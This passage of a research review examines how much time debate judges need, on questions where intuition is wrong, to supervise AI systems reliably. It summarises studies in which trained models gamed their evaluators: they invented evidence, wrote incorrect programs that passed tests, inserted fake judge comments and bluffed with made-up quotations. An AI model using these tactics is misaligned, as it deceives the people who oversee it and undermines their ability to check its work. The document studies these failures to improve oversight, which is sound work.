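| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Judge stopped just after changing sides | 8% | 2 |

The seven debates in which intuition misled the judge are the closest in this study to the coin debate, but they are few, and the intuitions concerned fictional characters and plots instead of physics. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge's initial confidence was between 45 and 55 per cent, so the false intuitions mostly arose from the question or the arguments, and were probably weaker than an intuitive theory someone has held since childhood.

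Nine debates were tagged for inattentiveness even though judges had no time limit. More time would not have helped these judges, who overlooked a clear argument. A reminder of the argument, such as a list of open disputes, might have helped.

In eight debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the first and after every change of sides, or giving judges a larger reward for being right.

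If the extra round had corrected all eight verdicts without changing any right ones, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 90 per cent. The gain would probably be smaller, since some of these judges would have kept their wrong answers and others might have abandoned right ones. It is also unclear how much early stopping contributed to the errors, because the researchers tagged only the debates that judges got wrong. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got right, stopping early would not be associated with error. Researchers with the transcripts could check this without a new experiment.

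However, the rule would take little extra time to try, since it adds one round to the debates where it applies. It protects best against judges who feel sure too soon. Judges who change sides more than once would add more rounds, so an experimenter might want to cap them.

### Three rounds for everyone

Khan and colleagues had AI systems argue about the same kind of stories and set every debate at three rounds, partly to prevent judges from ending too early. The debaters could answer each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third. Each argument had at most 150 words, so a full transcript had at most 900 words, or just under four minutes of reading.

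The 21 judges were right in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgements across the whole project. If those hours cover all the judgements, each took at least nine minutes on average, more than twice the time it takes to read a full transcript once. The judges evidently had time to reread, or to think and write their explanations.

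In one format judges only read a finished debate and gave a verdict, while in another they could question the debaters between rounds. The same judges were equally accurate in both formats. This weakens one explanation for the good results of Michael and colleagues, that their judges benefited from asking questions. However, the later experiment used AI debaters, which may have answered questions less well.

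Khan and colleagues also tagged the debates that judges got wrong, using similar categories. They attributed 5 per cent to intuition and 25 per cent to inattentiveness, compared with 29 and 38 per cent in the earlier study. Fixed rounds may have given judges a chance to correct their first impressions. But different people did the tagging, the judges had passed a stricter selection, and the AI debaters may have been worse at exploiting intuitions. In 67 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, which changing the judge's schedule would not fix.

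Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44 per cent said they would have found more than three rounds useful. Khan and colleagues tested up to six rounds with AI judges, which were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, became much less accurate after that. The researchers did not repeat this test with people, so the study doesn't show whether more rounds would have made the human judges more accurate.

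The judges' confidence ratings could be used to decide which cases get extra time. Judges of finished debates were at least 75 per cent sure in about 65 per cent of cases, and were right in 94 per cent of those. Overall accuracy was 88 per cent, so they must have been right in about 77 per cent of the remaining cases. About two-thirds of all the errors therefore fell in the third of cases where the judge was least sure. Giving another round or another hour to only those cases would cover most of the errors in about a third of the time needed to extend every case. This works when judges know that they are unsure, but on a counterintuitive question they could be confident in a wrong verdict.

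### Judges who already had an opinion

Only Rahman and colleagues recruited judges for their existing beliefs. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims such as one that surgical masks stop airborne germs better than homemade cloth masks. They said whether the claim was true and how sure they were, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. A task took about 11 minutes on average.

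| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debates and consultancies both had three rounds, but judges became more accurate only in debates, where they heard both sides. The model of the judging window would predict this if debates tended to move judges towards the truth and consultancies, half of which argued for a false answer, had no average effect. Among judges with mainstream views, consultancy even lowered accuracy, from 63.4 to about 56 per cent.

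The results also depended on how confident the judges were at the start. Among judges who were initially wrong, three rounds of debate changed the minds of 62 per cent of those with low confidence, 50 per cent of those with moderate confidence and 33 per cent of those with high confidence.

If all judges of some question were in that last group, the honest debater's expected reward would be 2 × 0.33 − 1, or about −0.33, and training would favour the wrong answer. In the experiment, most judges were right to begin with, and errors were less widely shared. A mistaken intuitive theory that nearly everyone holds would come closer to this case.

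These figures are hard to apply to counterintuitive science questions for two reasons. Opinions about COVID-19 are recent and tied to politics, unlike intuitive theories of motion. And every judge had to commit to an answer before the debate began, which may have made some of them less willing to change it, as it seemed to in one of the experiments on headlines. Rahman and colleagues also didn't vary the number of rounds or the time judges had, so nobody knows whether the confidently wrong judges would have changed their minds after six rounds or had stopped listening after one.

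### Why these studies cannot isolate time

The five experiments show no consistent relationship between judges' time and their accuracy. Judges with 90 seconds were right about as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges, who took 11 minutes. Judges with no time limit did much better than judges with five minutes, but they also had no story to search and had skilled debaters who answered their questions.

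| Difference between studies | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Access to the story | Judges who can search the source rely less on the debate |
| Pay | Payment per question rewards speed, and hourly pay does not |
| Selection of judges | Screened judges are more accurate whatever the window |
| Replies | A judge can't weigh a rebuttal that nobody wrote |
| Questions | Fictional plots, COVID-19 claims and physics involve different prior beliefs |

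Michael and colleagues cite the length of the debates, the judge's chance to ask questions and the judge's lack of access to the story as reasons their results differ from the earlier ones. They say the studies' accuracy figures are not comparable.

Of the five experiments, only the pilot rounds of the one-turn study compared judging windows directly. The longest and shortest windows differed by only one minute, the judges' pay encouraged them to finish early, and the questions were about stories the judges had no beliefs about. The result is some evidence that extra time doesn't always help judges, but little evidence about whether a judge with a false theory of motion needs ten minutes instead of two.

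To answer this, researchers could give the same finished debates to different judges, randomly assigning each judge a short or long time limit. Half of the debates would be about counterintuitive questions and half about matched questions where intuition is right. The researchers would pay judges by the hour and record how long they took. If time matters more for counterintuitive questions, the longer limit should raise accuracy more on those than on the matched ones.

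Such an experiment has to be fairly large. Suppose accuracy is around 75 per cent and the longer window raises it by ten percentage points more on counterintuitive questions than on others. The researchers would need about 590 independent judgements in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,400 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is more than twice the 953 judgements in Khan and colleagues' final test, but well below the number they collected over the whole project.

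## What short judging windows reward in debaters

If hurried judges prefer some arguments for reasons unrelated to truth, training will teach debaters to write those arguments. The arguments most likely to win this way are those that agree with the judge's intuition, take longer to check than to state, contain a lot of material, sound confident, or come at a favourable point in the debate. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters for human judges with different time limits, so the evidence is indirect. It is also stronger for some of these advantages than for others.

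### The coin debate at 20, 60 and 180 seconds

In the version of the coin debate below, the false answer is much shorter than the true one. The wording is invented, and nobody has tried it on judges. The dishonest debater opens with, "Gravity and the force of the throw. Something must be pushing the coin up, or it would fall at once."

The honest debater replies, "Only gravity acts on the coin. The hand pushed it, but a hand can only push what it touches, and it has let go. Only the air touches the coin now, and the question tells us to ignore the air. The throw gave the coin speed, but speed is not a force. A puck on smooth ice keeps sliding after it leaves the stick, even though nothing is pushing it, and the coin keeps rising for the same reason. Gravity gradually reduces the coin's upward speed to zero, and then the coin falls."

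The dishonest debater objects, "The puck slides sideways, so it has nothing to overcome. The coin is moving against gravity, and it can only do that while something stronger pushes it up." The honest debater answers, "Gravity needs time to stop the coin. When a driver brakes a car rolling in neutral, the car keeps moving until the brakes have taken away its speed, even though nothing is pushing it forward. Gravity slows the coin in the same way. If something stronger than gravity were pushing the coin up, the coin would speed up after leaving the hand, but it slows down from the moment of release."

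| Statement | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest opening | 20 | 5 seconds | 1 |
| Honest reply | 99 | 25 seconds | 5 |
| Dishonest objection | 28 | 7 seconds | 1 |
| Second honest reply | 67 | 17 seconds | 2 |

A step is a claim the judge has to accept for the argument to work. The first honest reply has five steps: the hand pushes the coin only while touching it, nothing else relevant touches the coin, speed is not a force, a moving object needs no push to keep moving, and gravity alone makes the coin slow down and turn. The second reply adds that a force takes time to stop a moving object and that a stronger upward push would make the coin speed up. The dishonest debater needs only two steps: a rising object must have an upward push, and this push must be stronger than gravity.

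| Window | What the judge has reached |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The dishonest opening and 60 words of the honest reply, up to the start of the puck example |
| 60 seconds | All four statements once, with about six seconds left |
| 180 seconds | All four statements once, with just over two minutes left |

After 20 seconds, the judge has read that the hand let go and that speed is not a force. But the honest debater has not yet explained why the coin keeps rising, so the judge has only the dishonest explanation. After 60 seconds, the judge has read everything but has had no time to think it through. If each of the seven honest steps takes ten seconds to consider, the judge needs about 124 seconds in all, well within the longest window. The judge doesn't need this extra time for the dishonest steps because the judge already believes them.

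A longer chain of steps can also fail in more places. If a hurried judge accepts each honest step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, they accept all seven steps of an argument with probability 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If having time to think raises the probability for each step to 0.97, the probability of accepting all seven rises to 0.81.

On a matched question, where intuition favours the right answer, the honest debater would be the one with the short claim, so a short window would put the honest side at little disadvantage.

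### Agreement with the judge's intuition

In the model of the judging window, the judge's intuition, *b*, counts in full regardless of the window's length, but the persuasiveness of the debate, *v*, is multiplied by the time, *T*. Raising *v* by 0.1 moves the final belief by 0.1 when *T* = 1 and by 1.6 when *T* = 16. So in a short window, the honest debater gains little from a better argument, and the dishonest debater gains most from a claim that sounds obvious.

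The advantage of appealing to a false intuition has the most direct support, because Kelemen and her co-authors found that hurried people accepted intuitive explanations they would otherwise reject. This tactic can also win without a deadline, as it did in some of the debates that Michael and colleagues examined.

However, a longer exchange can change existing opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions. Among participants who initially opposed the position being defended, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person from one of several groups. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and nobody argued the other side, so a debate judge would probably be harder to persuade.

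### Claims that are quick to state and slow to check

The shorter the judging window, the less a debater risks by inventing a statistic or quoting out of context. A debater can invent a statistic in one sentence, and the judge may need several minutes to find out that it is false. In the debates about stories, a judge could read a 250-character excerpt in about ten seconds, but might have to read several pages around it to work out whether the debater had taken it out of context.

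People seem poor at noticing false claims as they read. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the 2026 conversations and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

But those participants had no judging deadline, so a short window cannot explain why they missed the false claims. There was also no opposing debater to point the claims out to them. The results suggest that a persuader loses little by making false claims when nobody rebuts them, whatever the time limit. A short window could bring a debate closer to that situation if time runs out before the judge reads the rebuttal.

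### Bulk and visible evidence

Judges who cannot check an argument may be swayed by its length and the number of excerpts it includes. In the single-turn debates, where judges had 90 seconds, Parrish and colleagues found that each ten extra words in an argument raised the rate at which judges chose its answer by 1.2 percentage points, and each extra excerpt raised it by 4.2 points. They measured both effects against the choices of judges who saw only the story, which accounts for some answers being more plausible from the start.

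At six characters per word, the longest permitted argument had about 83 words. By these estimates, it would have about a five-point advantage over an argument half as long. An argument with three excerpts would have an 8.4-point advantage over an argument with one.

Neither figure shows that judges were fooled. The writers chose the length of their arguments and the number of excerpts, and a writer with a better case could probably find more to quote. Judges who saw the excerpts without the arguments also favoured the answer with more excerpts, by 2.8 points for each extra one. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ in length, so the preference for longer arguments did not favour either side overall. But the writers didn't know which answers were correct, and a debater that does know could learn to add words when its case is weak.

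Nobody has shown that time pressure caused these preferences. Parrish and colleagues did not compare them across different time limits, and a judge with ten minutes might value length just as much, or even more, since they would have time to read the extra words.

The experiments on persuasion support that second possibility, because making many claims worked well in them even without a short deadline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

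Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, and 78 per cent under other instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make information up, and this did not make it more persuasive. The false claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the model persuaded people.

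In experiments from 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues matched an AI to the pace of elite human debaters by making it write replies of about 55 words, each after about a minute and a half, instead of its usual 294 words in under a second. The average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that a word limit can remove much of the advantage of a debater who produces a lot of text.

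They also considered whether long, rapid messages persuade people by leaving them no chance to think of objections. If so, the effect should fade quickly, since opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. Five to ten months later, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect. This is some evidence against the idea, although both effects were small by then.

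Debate judges may give less weight to how much a debater says than these participants did, because they know each side is trying to win. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it intends to persuade them.

### Confidence and fluency

There is only weak evidence that a debater's confidence decides verdicts, even though it is an obvious shortcut for a judge in a hurry. A judge can tell within a few words whether a debater sounds sure, but needs much longer to tell whether they are right. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer intensifying words and hedged less than the human persuaders, but allowing for both differences did not reduce its advantage. Parrish and colleagues looked for words that distinguished the arguments judges chose from those they rejected and found no clear pattern.

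The evidence on fluency is slightly better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's arguments before and after training with rewards that stood in for human approval. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which readers easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and readers more often accepted them with complete confidence. Readers had lost a useful warning sign and now had to find errors of substance.

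### Speaking first or last

If a judge reads in order, a very short window favours whoever speaks first. If the first two statements in the coin debate were swapped, a judge with 20 seconds would read 80 of the honest debater's 99 words and none of the dishonest opening. With a slightly longer window, the last complete statement may have the advantage, because the judge never reaches the answer to it. In the original order, a judge with 40 seconds would stop 13 words into the second honest reply, just after the objection about gravity.

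None of the debate experiments with human judges tested whether the order of statements affects verdicts more under short windows. Some showed both sides' statements together, but a judge still has to read one before the other. Experimenters could randomize the order under short and long windows and compare how much verdicts change.

The closest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where the judge was a language model. One AI debater proposed solutions to maths problems and another criticised them. After the experimenters weakened the judge, its decisions were better when the first debater could reply to the criticism than when the critic had the last word. But the reply also gave the judge more material, which may fully explain the improvement.

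### How training amplifies a small bias

A preference of one or two percentage points hardly matters in a single debate, but training can turn it into a habit. Suppose a debater attaches three excerpts to 10 per cent of its arguments and one excerpt to the rest. Judges choose the first kind 54.2 per cent of the time and the second kind 45.8 per cent, a gap of 8.4 points, as in the estimate above. If each round of training reproduces both kinds in proportion to their wins, the odds of finding three excerpts are multiplied by 54.2/45.8, or about 1.18, every round:

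odds after *n* rounds = (1/9) × 1.18ⁿ

After about 26 rounds, 90 per cent of the arguments have three excerpts. If the gap is only 1.2 points, which is the estimated effect of ten extra words, the same change takes about 183 rounds. Real training methods update a model differently, but they often run for thousands of steps, so even a small preference can come to shape most arguments if judges apply it consistently.

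If both debaters learn to add excerpts, neither keeps an advantage, but the judge has more to read in the same time. But when the correct answer is counterintuitive, only the dishonest debater can agree with the judge's intuition, and that advantage remains however well both sides are trained.

Selection can have this effect even without changing the model. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on past conversations to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the average number of claims by 1.15, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

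### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen when training changes the model. They trained small language models to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and to write programs. People then judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| What earned reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
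|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval by judges with no time limit (stories) | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Predicted preferences of users of a public chatbot site (stories) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing the two simplest tests (programs) | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, selected misleading passages and made subtler errors about cause and effect. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models, since they used the full three minutes on the stories for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs.

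The people with time limits evaluated the finished models but had no part in training them, so these results don't prove that hurried judges teach models to deceive. In the first row of the table, the reward came from a model of judges who had worked without time limits, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points. In the second row, the reward came from site users, who Wen and colleagues say often spend as little as a minute on a judgement, and acceptance rose by 23.5 points. The two rewards also differed in other ways, but the similar increases give no sign that slower feedback would have prevented the problem.

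The flaws in the reward seem to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment also had no opposing debater, so it resembles consultancy more than debate.

### Debate training with a model as judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps by training a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems with and without a critic, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They kept the correct answers out of training, so they could use them to check how well the judge was doing.

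Without a critic, the trained model learned to exploit the judge. It used an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy rose and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept growing.

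With a critic, these tricks largely disappeared and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge when the rules allowed it. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, although Kenton and colleagues note that they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes used bold type and emphatic language to dominate the debate. Kenton and colleagues also describe experiments by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy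 but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

The most relevant test for short windows used a weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it probably could not solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations, falsely accused the other debater of misreading the question, and wrote in capitals, which easily swayed the judge. When the other debater got a turn to answer, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved without that turn.

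This is evidence that a judge who thinks less rewards bluffing, and that a reply can partly offset this effect. But the weakened judge still read the whole debate. A person with a short window may never read the reply, so adding one would help only if they had time to reach it.

In a further test, the experimenters trained a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned to identify the correct verdict but was slow to learn to persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or stubborn. An honest debater could face the same difficulty on a counterintuitive question.

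### When tight limits reward clarity

A tight limit can also make honest debaters clearer. In the coin debate, an honest debater who expects a 20-second window could reply, "Only gravity. The hand has let go, and a moving object needs no push to keep moving, like a puck on ice." A judge could read this 22-word reply and the dishonest opening in about 11 seconds, leaving nine seconds to think about the puck. A limit could also hurt a debater who hides a weak case in confusing prose, if the judge treats confusion as a reason for doubt.

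Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested how easily people could check a model's maths solutions in 45 seconds each. They first trained the model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. People became slower and less accurate at judging them. Obscure writing can therefore develop even without an incentive to mislead the reader.

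They then trained a model against a much smaller one, called the verifier, which learned to predict whether solutions were correct. In one role, the larger model earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other for incorrect solutions that did. As training went on, people with 45 seconds became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions from the first role. They became less accurate on those from the second, which contained subtler errors such as a mistake in turning words into an equation. (That last result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws.)

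In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training that made honest solutions easier to check also made dishonest ones harder to catch. Whether a hurried judge gains overall depends on which effect is larger. The experiment doesn't show that the time limit encouraged clarity, because it used only one limit and people took no part in the training. The training encouraged clarity by requiring solutions to convince a small verifier that had learned from known answers.

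The training worked in much the same way with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the size of the model writing the solutions, measured by computing power. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the size, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the model writing the solutions, the solutions were accurate but also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings, but they suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check solutions. A judging window may have a similar lower limit, below which debaters gain nothing by being clear.

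The model trained for clarity also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The rewriting made solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the experiment did not measure how easily human readers could follow them.

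An argument can also be easy to read but hard to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning may seem coherent from one line to the next and still leave out critical steps that only a strong model could fill in. The 22-word reply about the coin has this problem. Its claim that a moving object needs no push is what the judge doubts, and its only support is a single example. A judge who objects that the puck is not rising against gravity needs the longer reply.

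The conditions below seem to decide whether a short window rewards clear arguments or quick false ones.

| Condition | Favours clear arguments | Favours quick false claims |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's intuition | Agrees with the truth or is weak | Conflicts with the truth |
| Length of the honest case | Fits in the window with time to think | Runs past the end of the window |
| Checking a claim | Takes seconds, as with a line of arithmetic | Takes minutes, as with a passage out of context |
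| Replies | The judge has time to read them | The window closes first |
| Reward in training | Depends partly on known correct answers | Depends only on the judge's approval |

The last condition is the hardest to meet because debate is meant for questions whose answers the overseers don't know, whereas Kirchner and colleagues used maths problems with known answers. Developers could train debaters on questions whose answers the developers already know and hope that they will also argue clearly on other questions. But debaters that can tell the two kinds of question apart might argue clearly only when their trainers know the answer.

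## Verification steps for judges

A judge in a hurry can do little more than ask whether each claim sounds right. A verification step has the judge check one particular claim instead. This could help where extra time does not, because on a counterintuitive question the true claim may still sound wrong after long thought.

| Step | What the judge does | What the judge compares the claim with |
|---|---|---|
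| Certified quote | Reads an excerpt that the interface marks as verbatim | The source text |
| Yes-or-no query | Asks whether one statement is true | A trusted source |
| Written reason | Explains the verdict before giving it | Nothing external, unless the reason has to cite a check |
| Prediction before reading | Writes down an expected answer or observation | Later evidence |
| Answer to the strongest opposing point | States the best case against the intended verdict and replies to it | The other debater's argument |

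The written reason and the required answer are verification steps only in a loose sense, because a judge can complete both without consulting anything outside the debate.

### Certified quotes

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn. The interface highlighted these quotes in yellow, and a side panel showed them in story order. Debaters therefore could not invent passages, and judges could check the wording without reading the other 96.5 per cent of the text.

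But judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants revealed more of the story on average (about 1,600 characters, compared with about 980). Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote a lot because judges have no reason to trust them, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. A quote taken out of context can still mislead, but in a debate the opponent can supply the missing context.

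Verifying quotes also helps only if the judge pays attention to which quotes are verified. Khan and colleagues found that their language-model judges at first believed unverified quotes as much as verified ones. After the judges received strict instructions explaining the system, they discounted unverified quotes, including the honest debater's. Accuracy was low when the researchers changed the honest debater's quotes to unverified ones.

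The events in these experiments are fictional, so the story determines what is true. For the coin question, though, the honest debater could quote a textbook which says that gravity is the only force on the coin, and the dishonest debater could quote a sports manual on the force of a throw. Both quotes would be marked yellow, which confirms what each text says, but the judge would still have to decide which one is right about mechanics. A judge who holds the impetus theory may well prefer the manual. The two sides could agree on a textbook in advance, but many of the questions debate is meant for have no textbook.

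### Yes-or-no queries

A query lets the judge choose what to check. In a small experiment from 2026, language models played every part. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, and the judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The debaters could see a page-long description of the world, but the judge could not. After reading three rounds of debate, the judge could ask an "oracle", another copy of the larger model, whether the description supported a statement. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

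The experimenter ran three debates on each question, 318 in all, and had the judges decide the same transcripts with different numbers of queries. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

With two queries, the larger judge got about 30 debates wrong instead of six. The perfect score with 20 queries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge with no queries would be expected to make fewer than one error in 39 debates.

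The experimenter then read the debates that judges got right without queries and wrong with them. In about 60 per cent of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had said no. For example, one description said that a government had paid a penalty and did not mention any dispute. The judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute", and the oracle answered "no" when it should have said "not addressed". In about 80 per cent of the smaller judge's cases, it had instead asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a yes, and taken this as support for the dishonest answer.

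A more careful oracle would prevent many of the larger judge's errors, but not the smaller judge's, which came from choosing the wrong thing to check and reading too much into the result. Nobody has repeated the experiment with human judges, who might choose better, but people could easily make the same mistake about the coin. Suppose the judge asks, "Did the throw push the coin upwards?" A reliable source says yes, because the hand did push the coin before letting go, and the dishonest debater's case seems confirmed. If the judge instead asks, "Does anything push the coin upwards after it leaves the hand?", the source says no. A judge who believes the impetus theory has little reason to add "after it leaves the hand", since in that theory the push continues.

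The better query is also nearly the same as the original question, so if a trusted source can answer it, no debate is needed. Queries are more useful for smaller facts from which the judge can work out the answer, such as how quickly the coin slows down.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives another example from medicine, in which doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

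In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such designs stop people from following bad advice from an AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

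Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
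| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forced thinking recovered 19 of them. But forced thinking hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that when its advice was good, people were right about 72 per cent of the time with a plain explanation and about 67 per cent with forced thinking. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

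The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a plain pause. In Isler and Yilmaz's study, a pause did not help participants solve puzzles.

People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues report that forced thinking helped people high in this trait more. This was true for the complete answer, where their accuracy on bad advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' rose only from 3 to 6 per cent. Both groups gained about equally (21 and 17 points) on the easier part, choosing what to remove. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

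These results do not carry over easily to a counterintuitive question. Without the AI, participants found the right ingredient on the difficult meals 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. They had useful knowledge that bad advice had led them to set aside, and thinking for themselves helped them recover some of it. The judge of the coin debate, thinking alone, is likely to conclude wrongly that there is an upward force. A step that gives more weight to the judge's own first answer could then make the verdict worse.

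### Written reasons and required answers

The case for making judges answer the strongest opposing point rests mostly on analogy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says the 2021 experiment showed that people rely less on an AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong. But the experiment's three designs only required people to answer, wait or click, which they could do without thinking of an objection.

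Evidence on written justifications is also limited. Rahman and colleagues had every judge write a justification with the final verdict, so they could not measure its effect. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, writing a justification produced a small gain but took much more time.

In the coin debate, a judge who favours the upward force would have to say what pushes the coin after the hand lets go. "The force of the throw" would meet this requirement while only repeating the intuitive theory. A stricter instruction could require the judge to name the object that exerts each force. Earth exerts gravity, but the judge would find no object exerting the upward push, since the hand no longer touches the coin. This might make a careful judge hesitate, but it would not convince one who believes that the coin carries the force inside it.

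### Twenty minutes of research

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges make fewer errors when they have plenty of time and an independent source. The study used 106 freelancers and 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first gave a probability for each. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their probabilities again.

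Half of the participants also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer unread would have been at least as accurate as the participants, who did about 1,700 hours of research if everyone finished.

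Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat to tell good answers from bad ones, but it seldom led them to reject a bad one. Recording a first estimate did not prevent this, and because everyone recorded one, the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped.

Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had therefore become more sure. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely their search was to find an error. Suppose GPT-4 is right with probability 0.75, a search never finds a contradiction when it is right, and a search misses the error with probability *m* when it is wrong. After a search that finds nothing,

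P(right) = 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25*m*)

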